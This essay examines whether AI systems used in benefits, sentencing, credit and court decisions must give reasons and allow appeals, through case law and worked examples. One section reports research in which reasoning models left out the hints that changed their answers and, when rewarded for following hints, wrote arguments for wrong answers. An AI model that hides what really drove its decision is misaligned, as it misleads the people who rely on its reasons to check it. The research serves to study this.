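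London also thinks that relying on plausible explanations has harmed patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the plausible theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Researchers also had a convincing explanation for why high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would help people at high risk of lung cancer, but they had to stop their trial early because more of those people were getting cancer and dying. London would therefore limit a system to the tasks on which it has been tested, and compare it with current care in trials that measure patient outcomes.

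That lesson also applies to decisions about benefits. A fraud investigator's theory about why people who claim in January are dishonest may be persuasive but wrong. An office choosing between a tested system and a well-explained hunch should choose the system.

But the main argument applies poorly to benefit decisions. Doctors lack explanations because nobody designed the human body and researchers have discovered only part of how it works, whereas Parliament wrote the benefit rules. If a woman isn't entitled to money, some fact about her fails to meet some rule, and an office that can't say which fact and which rule hasn't finished deciding her claim. The comparison with medicine works better for forecasts, such as whether a defendant will return for trial, because no rule determines the answer.

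A patient and her doctor also usually want the same thing, whereas the office has a budget to protect and may suspect the claimant of lying, so the claimant has more reason to check its work. A patient can refuse a treatment, and she will often find out if it fails. A claimant whom the office wrongly turns down may never learn that she was entitled to the money. Even in medicine, opacity is easier to accept when a doctor makes the final decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the medical debate, found the case against autonomous opaque systems compelling, but not the case against every medical system that lacks explanations.

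Someone who cares only about accuracy may still want reasons, because claimants can use them to correct mistakes. Suppose the office can replace its opaque system with a simpler one that makes 90 mistakes in 1,000 claims instead of 80, but gives a case reason with every refusal. Of the 90 mistakes, 70 are wrongful refusals. If one in seven of those 70 claimants notices what is wrong and gets the office to correct it, both systems end up with 80 mistakes. If half of them do, the simpler system ends up with only 55. This assumes that nobody can correct the opaque system's mistakes and that nobody persuades the office to reverse a correct refusal, so the real advantage would be smaller. London's argument requires comparing tested results, and a fair test would include these corrections.

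### The double-standard debate

The reasons caseworkers give aren't always reliable either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think that people demand more transparency from software than any human decision-maker achieves. A lender may dislike a scruffy applicant within seconds and then sincerely explain the refusal by citing his debts. People often misunderstand their own motives, and nobody can inspect a brain to check the explanation.

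Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanation, and object only to having it cover a system's inner workings. When people explain a decision, even one they have thought about for months, they usually name the factor that mattered most and briefly say why it matters. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of automated decisions to take the same form. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "intentional stance" for explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires instead of by machinery.

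This seems right for the claimant, since a printout of ten million numerical weights wouldn't help her notice that the payslip belongs to somebody else. An article on Verfassungsblog, a Germany-based site on constitutional law, similarly proposes that public agencies keep the standard of explanation that already applies to human officials, partly because the agency then remains fully responsible for the decision and people can question the decision in ordinary language.

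Researchers whose work is described in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, think that people "delude" themselves that they understand human decisions. They also think it might do harm to demand more transparency from a more accurate algorithm than from a less accurate person. The magazine sensibly cautions that somebody has to show, in each field, that the algorithm is more accurate.

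Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a stricter standard for algorithms in some situations. One of their points is that when a technical detail makes a machine malfunction, nobody can understand what it is doing without an explanation of its design. Suppose a system reads a payslip dated 03/04, meaning 3 April, as 4 March. The office can tell the claimant that the system treated her pay as received in March, which is all she needs to correct her own claim. But unless somebody finds the fault in how the system reads dates, it will keep making the same mistake for everyone whose payslip has that layout.

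Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear who needs the explanation. A claimant can use the kind of reason that a good caseworker would give her. Engineers and auditors need to know more about a system than anyone could know about a caseworker, because a system's faults can affect more claims. If fifty caseworkers share 10,000 claims, one who misreads dates affects about 200 of them, while a system with the same fault affects all 10,000. Inspecting a system also invades nobody's privacy. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention privacy as a possible ground for a double standard, though they don't develop it.

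Another difference is that giving reasons changes how people decide later. A caseworker who tells one claimant that she refuses everybody over the limit will feel some pressure to refuse the next one, if only to avoid looking inconsistent. Her reasons can therefore become more accurate descriptions of what she does, even if they began as rationalisations. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen with a prediction algorithm, because it makes no use of the explanation attached to its output. If they are right, a caseworker's reasons would be a better guide to future decisions than a system's, even if both gave equally good reasons today.

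### When a system writes its own reasons

A stated reason can differ from whatever produced the decision in several ways. Some explanation tools build a second, simpler model that imitates the first, then describe the simpler one. If the two models agree on 950 claims out of 1,000, the tool will explain the other 50 by describing how the simpler model reached a different result. Even when the models agree, they may have reached the same answer in different ways.

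A language model can both decide a claim and write the letter. If the office later asks why it refused the claim, the model produces a plausible answer from the file and the decision, much as it would explain somebody else's decision. It may have no access to a record of the calculations that led to the refusal. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is an improvement because the written steps can affect the result, but they can still omit something that influenced it.

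In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and other researchers at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation was not evidence that it was complete.

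In a further experiment, they rewarded a model during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the test it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

Both models date from early 2025, and multiple-choice questions are not benefit claims, so these percentages are a poor guide to any system an office might buy today. But an office could easily copy the method. It could take 1,000 old claims, add a note to each file saying the claimant was rude on the phone, and run them through the system again. Suppose the note turns 40 awards into refusals, and only 10 of the 40 letters mention it. The other 30 people would receive reasons that left out the note, even though it had changed the outcome of their claims.

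For some refusals this hardly matters. If the woman earned £1,430 and the limit is £1,300, the refusal is correct, whatever went on inside the system. Anyone can check a reason of this kind without trusting the system that wrote it. Vredenburgh similarly argues that people can usually hold an institution to account without knowing what motivated it, as long as they know the rules and why those rules justify the decision.

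Whether the stated reasons are the real ones matters much more when the decision calls for judgment. Suppose the system decides that the claimant lives with a partner, and its letter mentions that her former husband stays four nights a week and minds the children. Those facts could support either answer, and a note about her rudeness that the letter leaves out may have made the difference. If it did, she could dispute what the four nights show without reaching the real cause, and reading the letter more closely wouldn't reveal it. Finding it would require comparing many decisions, as courts do in American discrimination cases when they look for suspicious patterns in whom an employer hires.

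A model's written reasoning may be more trustworthy on hard problems than on easy ones. CLAI's *The AI Black Box*, which is about medical AI, distinguishes cases in which a model can't reach the answer without writing out its steps from cases in which it writes them only because it has learned to. By that distinction, a model that has to reconcile twelve payslips covering different periods may depend on its written sums, but one that can classify a household without written steps may give reasons mostly out of habit. *The AI Black Box* also warns that future models may do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read.

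### Explanations that make people less likely to appeal

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin have tested how people react to explanations of AI-assisted court decisions. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, they asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had used AI in deciding a case against them. One group read about how the AI worked, another read about how it had reached its recommendation, and a third group got no explanation.

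Explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. They also made people less inclined to appeal. The average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 for people who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 for those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. People who got an explanation still leaned slightly towards appealing. A feeling of respect accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust.

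Courts might welcome this result, and so might losing parties who would otherwise have spent money on a hopeless appeal. But the study measured how people felt about an imaginary ruling, so it can't show whether the explanations discouraged people who would have lost their appeals or people who would have won. A general explanation of how the AI worked discouraged appeals nearly as much as an explanation of the recommendation itself, which is a little worrying because a general explanation contains nothing about the case that a losing party could check.

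Wasserman Rozen and colleagues had warned of something like this in 2023. They thought automated explanations would serve only the last of their four purposes, making people accept authority, and would do so whether or not the explanations were good. They cite research in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification, and an early study of GPT-4 which found that it could give coherent explanations for wrong answers.

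Whether the effect is welcome depends on who stops appealing. Suppose the office refuses 200 people, and half of them would appeal if they got no explanation. The office tries two new letters: a courteous one explaining how carefully it tested its system, and one giving the income, the limit and the payslip the system used.

| Letter | Appeals from the 60 people wrongly refused | Appeals from the 140 people rightly refused | Total appeals |
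|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Courteous account of the system | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Case reason | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Both letters cut appeals by a fifth. The courteous letter discourages everyone equally, so six people who would have challenged a wrongful refusal no longer do. The letter with the case reason helps people work out whether they have been wronged, so appeals rise among people who were wrongly refused and fall among the rest. An office couldn't detect this difference by counting appeals alone. It would have to send each letter to a random half of the people it refuses, then investigate some of the refusals that nobody challenged.

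## Meeting what courts require when a decision rests on a system's output

If the office won't tell a claimant why it refused her, she may be able to get a court to make it explain. Judges in several countries have ruled on decisions about prison, jobs, credit and schooling that relied, or seemed to rely, on a system's output. They had to consider the questions raised by premises 3 and 4: whether a system may decide in place of the person appointed to do so, and what the affected person must be able to check.

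### A secret risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge had a report with three COMPAS scores, all putting him at high risk. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

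COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, keeps secret how it calculates scores, so neither Loomis nor the judge knew how much each fact had counted toward his. Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and couldn't check the scores. He also claimed a right to an individual sentence, but a COMPAS score is based on how a group of similar offenders behaved.

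In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It pointed out that Loomis could check the report's list of 21 questions and answers, such as how many times the police had arrested him (12), and could argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. But it also ruled that such scores may not determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison, and may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely live under supervision in the community.

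The court required every report containing COMPAS scores to include four warnings for judges: the maker keeps the weighting secret, nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, some studies suggest that it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change. The second warning means that courts may use the scores without knowing how accurate they are in that state. New York had found COMPAS satisfactory. In California, researchers could not recommend it in 2007, but a 2010 study described it as reliable.

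Checking 21 answers would help a defendant whose report listed somebody else's arrests. But no defendant can see the weights COMPAS uses, so checking the answers would not help someone whose risk score was too high because COMPAS gave too much weight to having friends with criminal records.

The rule that a score must not be determinative is also hard to apply. A judge who would choose prison anyway doesn't need the score, and in a close case any factor the judge takes seriously may settle the outcome. Loomis's judge said afterwards that the scores had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without them. That may be true, but nobody could test it, because even a randomised trial like the one in Dane County can't show what a judge would have done in a particular case.

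The court did accept COMPAS's use of gender, partly because it made the scores more accurate. That justifies including gender in the calculation, but it doesn't justify letting the score decide the sentence. Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to consider both COMPAS's secrecy and its use of gender (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*), but the Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### Scores that teachers could not check

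From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a system owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and used the resulting score to sort teachers into five categories. Teachers who scored below −2 were rated "well below" average, and those just above −2 were rated "below".

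The district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It defended the system on grounds close to the superiority argument. It wanted an effective teacher in every classroom, and said that much of the academic community had examined and endorsed models of this kind.

Teachers could not check their scores because SAS treated its software as a trade secret. The district didn't check them either. The teachers' expert had much more access to the code than any teacher would have had and still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not promptly correct them, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

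In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial. It relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the laboratory had destroyed the samples, so the controllers couldn't have them retested. The controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and could question its director, but the court didn't consider that enough. The Houston teachers likewise had a general description of EVAAS but no way to check their own results.

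The district objected that due process doesn't entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by publishing its secrets. The court agreed, but said a district can't violate its employees' rights to protect those secrets. If an agency can't use a secret algorithm fairly, the court reasoned, the remedy is to stop using it for such decisions rather than to publish the secrets. The court also rejected the argument that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider, which it found impossible to believe when the district was using the same score to identify the teachers it wanted to remove.

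The teachers lost a second claim, that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be a rational basis for decisions. The constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with effectiveness, if effectiveness meant improving test results. The district could therefore use a rather inaccurate measure of teaching, but the teachers had a good claim if they couldn't check whether SAS had calculated it correctly.

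This distinction counts against premise 4. If the district had proved that EVAAS identified good teachers better than any headteacher could, that would have strengthened its defence against the claim it defeated anyway, but not against the other claim. A teacher whose students' results had been recorded under a colleague's name would still have had no way to discover the mistake.

The Houston ruling can be reconciled with *Loomis* because the facts differed. Both makers kept their calculations secret, but Loomis could at least check the facts about himself, and the Wisconsin court accepted that his scores had not been decisive. To check a score, a Houston teacher needed test data about other teachers' students, because an error in one score could affect the rest. Even allowing for these differences, the Texas court took the right to check a calculation much more seriously.

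The case settled before trial. In October 2017 the district agreed to stop using the system and pay $237,000 towards the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The settlement leaves open how much a vendor would have to disclose, and other courts don't have to follow one trial court's preliminary ruling.

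### When a credit score is already a decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A law, a contract or the person's explicit consent can justify an exception, but only with safeguards.

Firms could avoid the rule by dividing the work. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay, and banks use its scores when deciding on loans. SCHUFA can say that it only supplies a number, and a bank can say that its own staff made the decision.

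After being refused a loan, an applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan.

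The Court of Justice wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, only the bank would have to explain the logic behind it, but banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The ruling makes SCHUFA responsible for explaining them. It also weakens the common defence that an automated system only advises, because a person who nearly always follows the advice may not be making a decision in the legal sense.

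The Court of Justice left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised such scoring. It also didn't say how much reliance counts as strong. Frequent agreement between staff and a system isn't enough to show strong reliance, because good staff will often agree with a good system. In the running example, caseworkers who never saw the system's verdict would agree with it in 794 of 1,000 claims if their errors were independent of the system's. If caseworkers who do see the verdict agree with it in 990, the verdict is probably settling many of the claims on which they would otherwise have disagreed.

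Accuracy is one of the safeguards in this law. Under the regulation's preamble, firms should use suitable statistical methods and keep the risk of errors low, and the Court of Justice mentioned these duties alongside the right to contest a decision. A firm that meets these duties must still let people contest its decisions.

### Describing the procedure actually applied

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice said for the first time what a firm must explain when someone asks about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court had already ruled that Dun & Bradstreet owed the customer meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, but the city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling thought the firm had disclosed enough.

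The Court of Justice held that the firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so that the customer can give their view and contest the decision. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not meet this requirement. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

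Citing the system's track record fails this test because it describes neither a procedure nor the claimant's data. The office might meet the test by telling her that it would have paid her claim if her March income had been £1,290 instead of £1,430.

The words "actually applied" should also bar a firm from sending a customer a plausible account that a language model wrote after the decision, though the customer has no easy way to detect this.

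Dun & Bradstreet, like Northpointe and SAS, relied on trade secrecy. The Court of Justice ruled that Austrian law could not impose a blanket rule refusing access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A firm claiming trade secrecy must instead show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the person's. This is a sensible compromise, since a judge can examine the secret without publishing it. But the ruling doesn't establish how much a customer will learn if the judge finds the secret genuine.

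### Article 86 and the postponed duties

The GDPR's protection against automated decisions may not apply if a human caseworker actually considers each claim. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act was meant to help people in that position. It lets them ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made it. The decision must be based on the output of certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing credit and eligibility for public benefits.

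The organization using the system, such as the benefits office, must give this explanation, not the firm that built it. The explanation must cover both the system's role and the main elements of the decision. "The system recommended refusal, and a caseworker confirmed it" describes the system's role but leaves out the main elements. Stating the income and the limit would supply those elements but wouldn't show whether the caseworker had looked at the file. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it fills gaps in the GDPR without replacing it.

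In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for other high-risk systems. The effect on Article 86 is less clear. The European Commission's original proposal postponed the rules that classify high-risk systems and set the duties for them, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026.

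On one reading, people can already ask for explanations. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and an office could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. A claimant could reply that the Act lists the high-risk uses in plain words, so anyone can tell that a benefits system is on the list. If she needs an explanation before December 2027, she would do better to rely on the GDPR or her country's own administrative law, if either covers her case.

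### An arbitrator's non-existent authorities

In the American and European cases, everyone knew that a system had produced the score. In two rulings from 2026, one side suspected that a human decision-maker had secretly relied on AI.

The first began with a care home in Montreal that wanted about C$1.2 million from the public health authority for beds it had kept available. An arbitrator, whom the two sides had to pick from a list of ten, held a half-day hearing in July 2025. He dismissed the claim because the care home had missed a 90-day deadline to give notice of the dispute. The article and all the court and arbitration decisions he cited to support his own reasoning did not exist.

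In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitral award and ordered the parties to choose another arbitrator. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

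In Quebec, a judge may not review the merits of an arbitrator's decision, so the court could not overturn the award for being wrong, and even a legally weak award normally stands. The arbitrator's conclusion may well have been correct, since the judge, Martin Sheehan, noted that an appeal court had already enforced a similar notice requirement in a construction contract. The award failed because the parties had agreed to a decision by the arbitrator, and Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result.

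The health authority argued that using AI isn't one of the legal grounds for annulment, and that without an expert the court shouldn't conclude that the arbitrator had used it. Nobody in the case claimed that AI's judgment is better than an arbitrator's. The health authority also cited cases in which Canadian courts had upheld immigration decisions made with the help of a program called Chinook. Sheehan distinguished those cases because the evidence showed that an immigration officer had made each decision, while Chinook only displayed information from the file.

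One of Sheehan's reasons for requiring arbitrators to write their own decisions is that people often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it in writing. If the arbitrator had looked for real cases and read them, he might have changed his mind. A defender of AI could fairly reply that a better system would find real cases and reason well about them, but this doesn't address Sheehan's other reason, that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that arbitrator's decision.

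The fake citations do not necessarily show that the arbitrator delegated the decision to AI. He could have made up his own mind about the deadline and then carelessly relied on a chatbot for supporting authorities. Sheehan thought delegation was the inevitable conclusion because every authority was fictitious, but this is strong evidence only that the arbitrator didn't check his sources, and weaker evidence about who chose the result.

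Sheehan allowed that an award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI only slightly or on a less important issue. A court hearing an ordinary appeal might also uphold a correct decision despite a procedural fault, though he didn't need to decide that. The ruling therefore leaves open the possibility that a correct result could save an improperly delegated decision.

### A judge's non-existent case

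The second dispute was about whether a divorced father could move his two children in Johannesburg from their private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge, a lawyer sitting temporarily as a judge, ruled against him, and he asked for permission to appeal. In March 2026 the acting judge refused permission and ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father took his case to a higher court.

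The judgment giving that order contained at least 11 citation errors. Some real cases had the wrong references, one quotation combined passages from different judgments, and one case, cited five times, did not exist. Both sides agreed that the mother's lawyer hadn't supplied the false references.

In *FJL v TGO* (2026), three judges of the High Court of South Africa heard the father's appeal, and all upheld the order. Two thought the order plainly right and declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, considered AI the most plausible explanation for the non-existent case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She thought the errors amounted on their face to professional misconduct, which the acting judge would have to answer.

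Opperman wrote that if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to a hearing before a court. Such a decision would also break the oath that acting judges take. She didn't make this depend on the machine being inaccurate. The remark is not binding, because it concerns a finding she did not make, but in *The right to a human judge*, the South African law firm Webber Wentzel expects it to influence later cases.

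Opperman decided the question again using real law and reached the same result as the acting judge. The right remedy for the father's complaint about how the court had reached its decision was a proper decision, and he still lost. India's Supreme Court is stricter. In a July 2026 judgment that Opperman quotes, it said that a decision relying on fake AI-generated precedents is no decision at all, and that courts must set it aside even if the fake material did not directly affect the outcome.

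The Indian rule is easy to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check their sources, but it can be wasteful. If the Johannesburg court had sent the case back for rehearing, the children would have waited longer to learn where they would go to school, and the answer would probably have been the same. Opperman's approach seems better when the appeal court can decide the matter itself. The Quebec court couldn't, because it had no power to review the merits.

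### Telling help from delegation

None of these courts objects to help as such. A British tax judge openly used AI to summarise documents for a ruling on the disclosure of papers, according to Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*. He said the task suited AI because the dispute was entirely on paper and didn't depend on anyone's honesty, and he described the weighing of the arguments as "entirely mine".

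Courts had made a similar distinction for human assistants. Dario Milo wrote the first draft of an arbitrator's award as a trainee in 1999, and the losing company went to court when it found out. Milo (2026) recalls in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* that South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal asked whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues. It upheld the award because the parties had agreed to the assistant's help and the arbitrator had directed and revised the work.

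That is also the right question for AI, but it is much harder to answer. Milo could have testified about what the arbitrator told him to write. With AI, the evidence would usually be in the judge's private drafts, and Webber Wentzel points out that South African law keeps judges' deliberations confidential and presumes that they honour their oath. The lawyers in Quebec and Johannesburg had fake citations to find, but Law360 asks how anyone would detect excessive reliance without such obvious errors.

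More accurate systems will make it harder to detect when a judge has signed a draft without reading it. If a model cites only real cases and describes them correctly, its draft will contain no citation errors to show that the judge didn't check it.

Disclosure would help more than hunting for mistakes. Under guidance in England and Wales, judges generally don't have to describe their preparatory work, and New Zealand's guidance tells them they needn't disclose using a chatbot. But Council of Europe guidelines say that parties have a right to know which parts of a ruling were AI-assisted. According to press reports cited by Webber Wentzel, a draft South African policy would require judges to name the tool and say what it contributed. A judge could still lie or sincerely overestimate their own part in the work, but there would be a statement to check.

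### Whether accuracy has replaced reasons or a human decision

None of these courts treated accuracy as a substitute for reasons, or for a decision by the person appointed to make it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court came closest to deferring to a system. It let a judge use scores that nobody could fully explain, but required the decision to rest on more than the scores. In Houston, accuracy mattered to whether the district could rationally use a measure, and in Europe it is one of several things a firm must ensure. The judges in Quebec and Johannesburg objected to the delegation itself as well as to the mistakes that revealed it.

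These cases are weaker evidence against the superiority argument than they may seem, because no court ruled on a system proven better than the people it replaced. Wisconsin hadn't validated COMPAS, the Houston parties disagreed about whether anyone had validated EVAAS, and the authorities cited in the Canadian award did not exist. A lawyer with solid evidence that a system scores 92% and the people it replaces score 85% could fairly say that her case is new.

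She would still have to explain why the difference matters to the rules these courts applied. A teacher has a right to check a score because any single score may be wrong, and that remains true when a system is right 92% of the time. A party's right to the arbitrator it chose doesn't depend on that arbitrator being the most accurate available. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (Meliniotis, 2026) argues similarly that the main obstacle to fully automated arbitration in English law is whether an algorithm's output can be the kind of judgment a state should enforce, rather than today's technical weaknesses.

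Most of these rules can change. Parties can agree to an AI arbitrator, and the GDPR lets legislatures authorise automated decisions if they provide safeguards. Evidence that a system is accurate would be a good argument for such a law. Until a legislature passes one, an office needs a legal power to let its system decide claims, and a claimant who asks why her claim was refused can often insist on more than the system's success rate.

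## Setting up appeals against a system that is usually right

Suppose the benefits office tells the claimant why it refused her and lets her appeal to a senior caseworker. The system decides 92% of claims correctly and the caseworker 85%, so a manager might object that the office is letting the caseworker overrule a more accurate system. If appeals make decisions less accurate, the system's accuracy is a strong argument for premise 4, that the office owes her no appeal.

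The caseworker hears only the claims that people choose to appeal, and the system does much worse on those than on claims in general. If she reheard every claim, the manager would be right.

### Why a less accurate reviewer can help

In 1,000 claims, the system wrongly refuses 60 people and wrongly pays 20. Suppose that all 60 wrongly refused people appeal, along with 100 of the 140 people it rightly refused, and that nobody appeals against a payment. A reviewer who judges 85% of both good and bad claims correctly reverses 51 of the 60 wrongful refusals. She also reverses 15 of the 100 correct refusals, which creates 15 wrongful payments.

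| | Before appeals | Corrected | Added | After appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 60 | 51 | 0 | 9 |
| Wrongful payments | 20 | 0 | 15 | 35 |
| All mistakes | 80 | 51 | 15 | 44 |

Appeals raise the office's accuracy from 92% to 95.6%, even though the reviewer is less accurate than the system.

In general, review reduces the number of mistakes whenever the reviewer is more accurate than the system on the appealed cases alone. If the system was right in a share *s* of *n* appealed cases, it made *n*(1 − *s*) mistakes, and a reviewer who is right in a share *r* of the same cases leaves *n*(1 − *r*). Here the system was right in 100 of the 160 appealed cases, so the reviewer must be right in more than 62.5% of them. A reviewer who upheld every refusal without opening the file would change no decisions and be right in exactly 62.5% of the appealed cases.

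The manager's objection wrongly treats appeals as a random sample of decisions. If the office reviewed 100 decisions chosen at random, the system would have got about 92 right and 8 wrong. The reviewer would correct about 7 mistakes and add about 14. She would need to be right more than 92% of the time to correct more mistakes than she added. But only refused people appeal, and only 70% of the system's refusals are correct. People also know things about their own lives, so those with good claims are more likely to appeal.

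Even so, the manager could be right about a much more accurate system. Suppose a later version wrongly refuses only 10 people, and 100 rightly refused people still appeal. The system is right in 100 of 110 appeals, or 91%, and the same reviewer would correct 8.5 mistakes and add 15. When she thinks a refusal was wrong, she is right only 36% of the time (8.5 out of 23.5). The office would then need more accurate reviewers, or a rule that a reviewer may reverse a refusal only on new evidence.

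The 85% may also be too optimistic, because appealed claims can be harder than ordinary ones. If a reviewer rereads a file that contains somebody else's payslip, she will probably repeat the system's mistake. Suppose she reverses only 12 of the 60 wrongful refusals and still reverses 15 of the correct ones. She is right in 97 of 160 appeals, or 60.6%, and the appeals add three mistakes overall. An office can find out whether its appeals reduce mistakes by thoroughly investigating a sample of appealed claims and counting how often the system and the reviewer were right.

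In the first example, the reviewer corrects 51 wrongful refusals but makes 15 wrongful payments, so the appeals do more harm than good only if a wrongful payment is more than 3.4 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Few people would think it is that much worse when the decision is about a week's housing money.

### Four levels of contesting a decision

A reviewer does better than the system mainly when she has evidence that something went wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what that evidence could be. They distinguish contesting a decision from "recourse", changing one's situation to get a different result. A rejected borrower who pays off a credit card and applies again is using recourse and accepts that the bank was right the first time. A borrower who contests the decision says the bank was wrong and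 that she would have repaid the loan.

The bank can't observe whether she will repay, so it estimates the probability from facts it has recorded about her, such as income and debts. It refuses her if the probability is too low. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four things she might establish about this process, from strongest to weakest.

| Level | What the borrower establishes | Evidence that can support it |
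|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank is wrong about her: she would repay | Important facts that the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision isn't the one that the facts the model uses justify | Wrong data, or disagreement between equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone similar to her | Some explanations, combined with common sense |
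| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for someone similar to her | Other explanations, combined with common sense |

The paper's main finding is that common explanation tools reach only the two lowest levels. For example, a tool might report that the bank's model would have been more willing to lend if she had asked for a larger loan. She may be right that this is absurd and that the model has made an error, but the error might affect only people slightly different from her, and her own refusal could still be correct. Most models make some mistakes, so the bank could admit this one and still refuse her. The paper proves this limit for three kinds of explanation, even if the person's common sense is assumed to be right.

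Reasons can still be useful to the benefits claimant despite this result. The tools in the paper show how a model's output changes when the facts change, whereas a letter stating her March income lets her see which figure the office used. If that figure is wrong, she has evidence at the second level.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

The simplest evidence for an appeal is that the system used wrong data. Freiesleben and colleagues mention public records that belong to another person with the same name, as happened with the claimant's payslip. They recommend letting people see the data the model used and try the model with corrected values. If the system pays the claim when given the right income, the office can't defend the refusal without doubting its own system.

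A system can also misapply a rule to correct data. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes that every contestable system come with a precise written specification of the rules it must obey. When somebody contests a decision, an investigator checks whether the system followed those rules in that case. The paper's example is Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. Lufthansa at first said that the algorithm had acted autonomously. The German regulator cleared the airline but rejected that excuse.

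The paper suggests two rules that an investigator could have checked: the airline must sell out the cheaper seats before offering more expensive ones, and the price range for each class of seat must stay within 30% of its average over the previous five years. Anyone with the sales records could test these rules without understanding the algorithm. An income limit is just as easy to test. The method works less well for a vague rule such as "lives with a partner".

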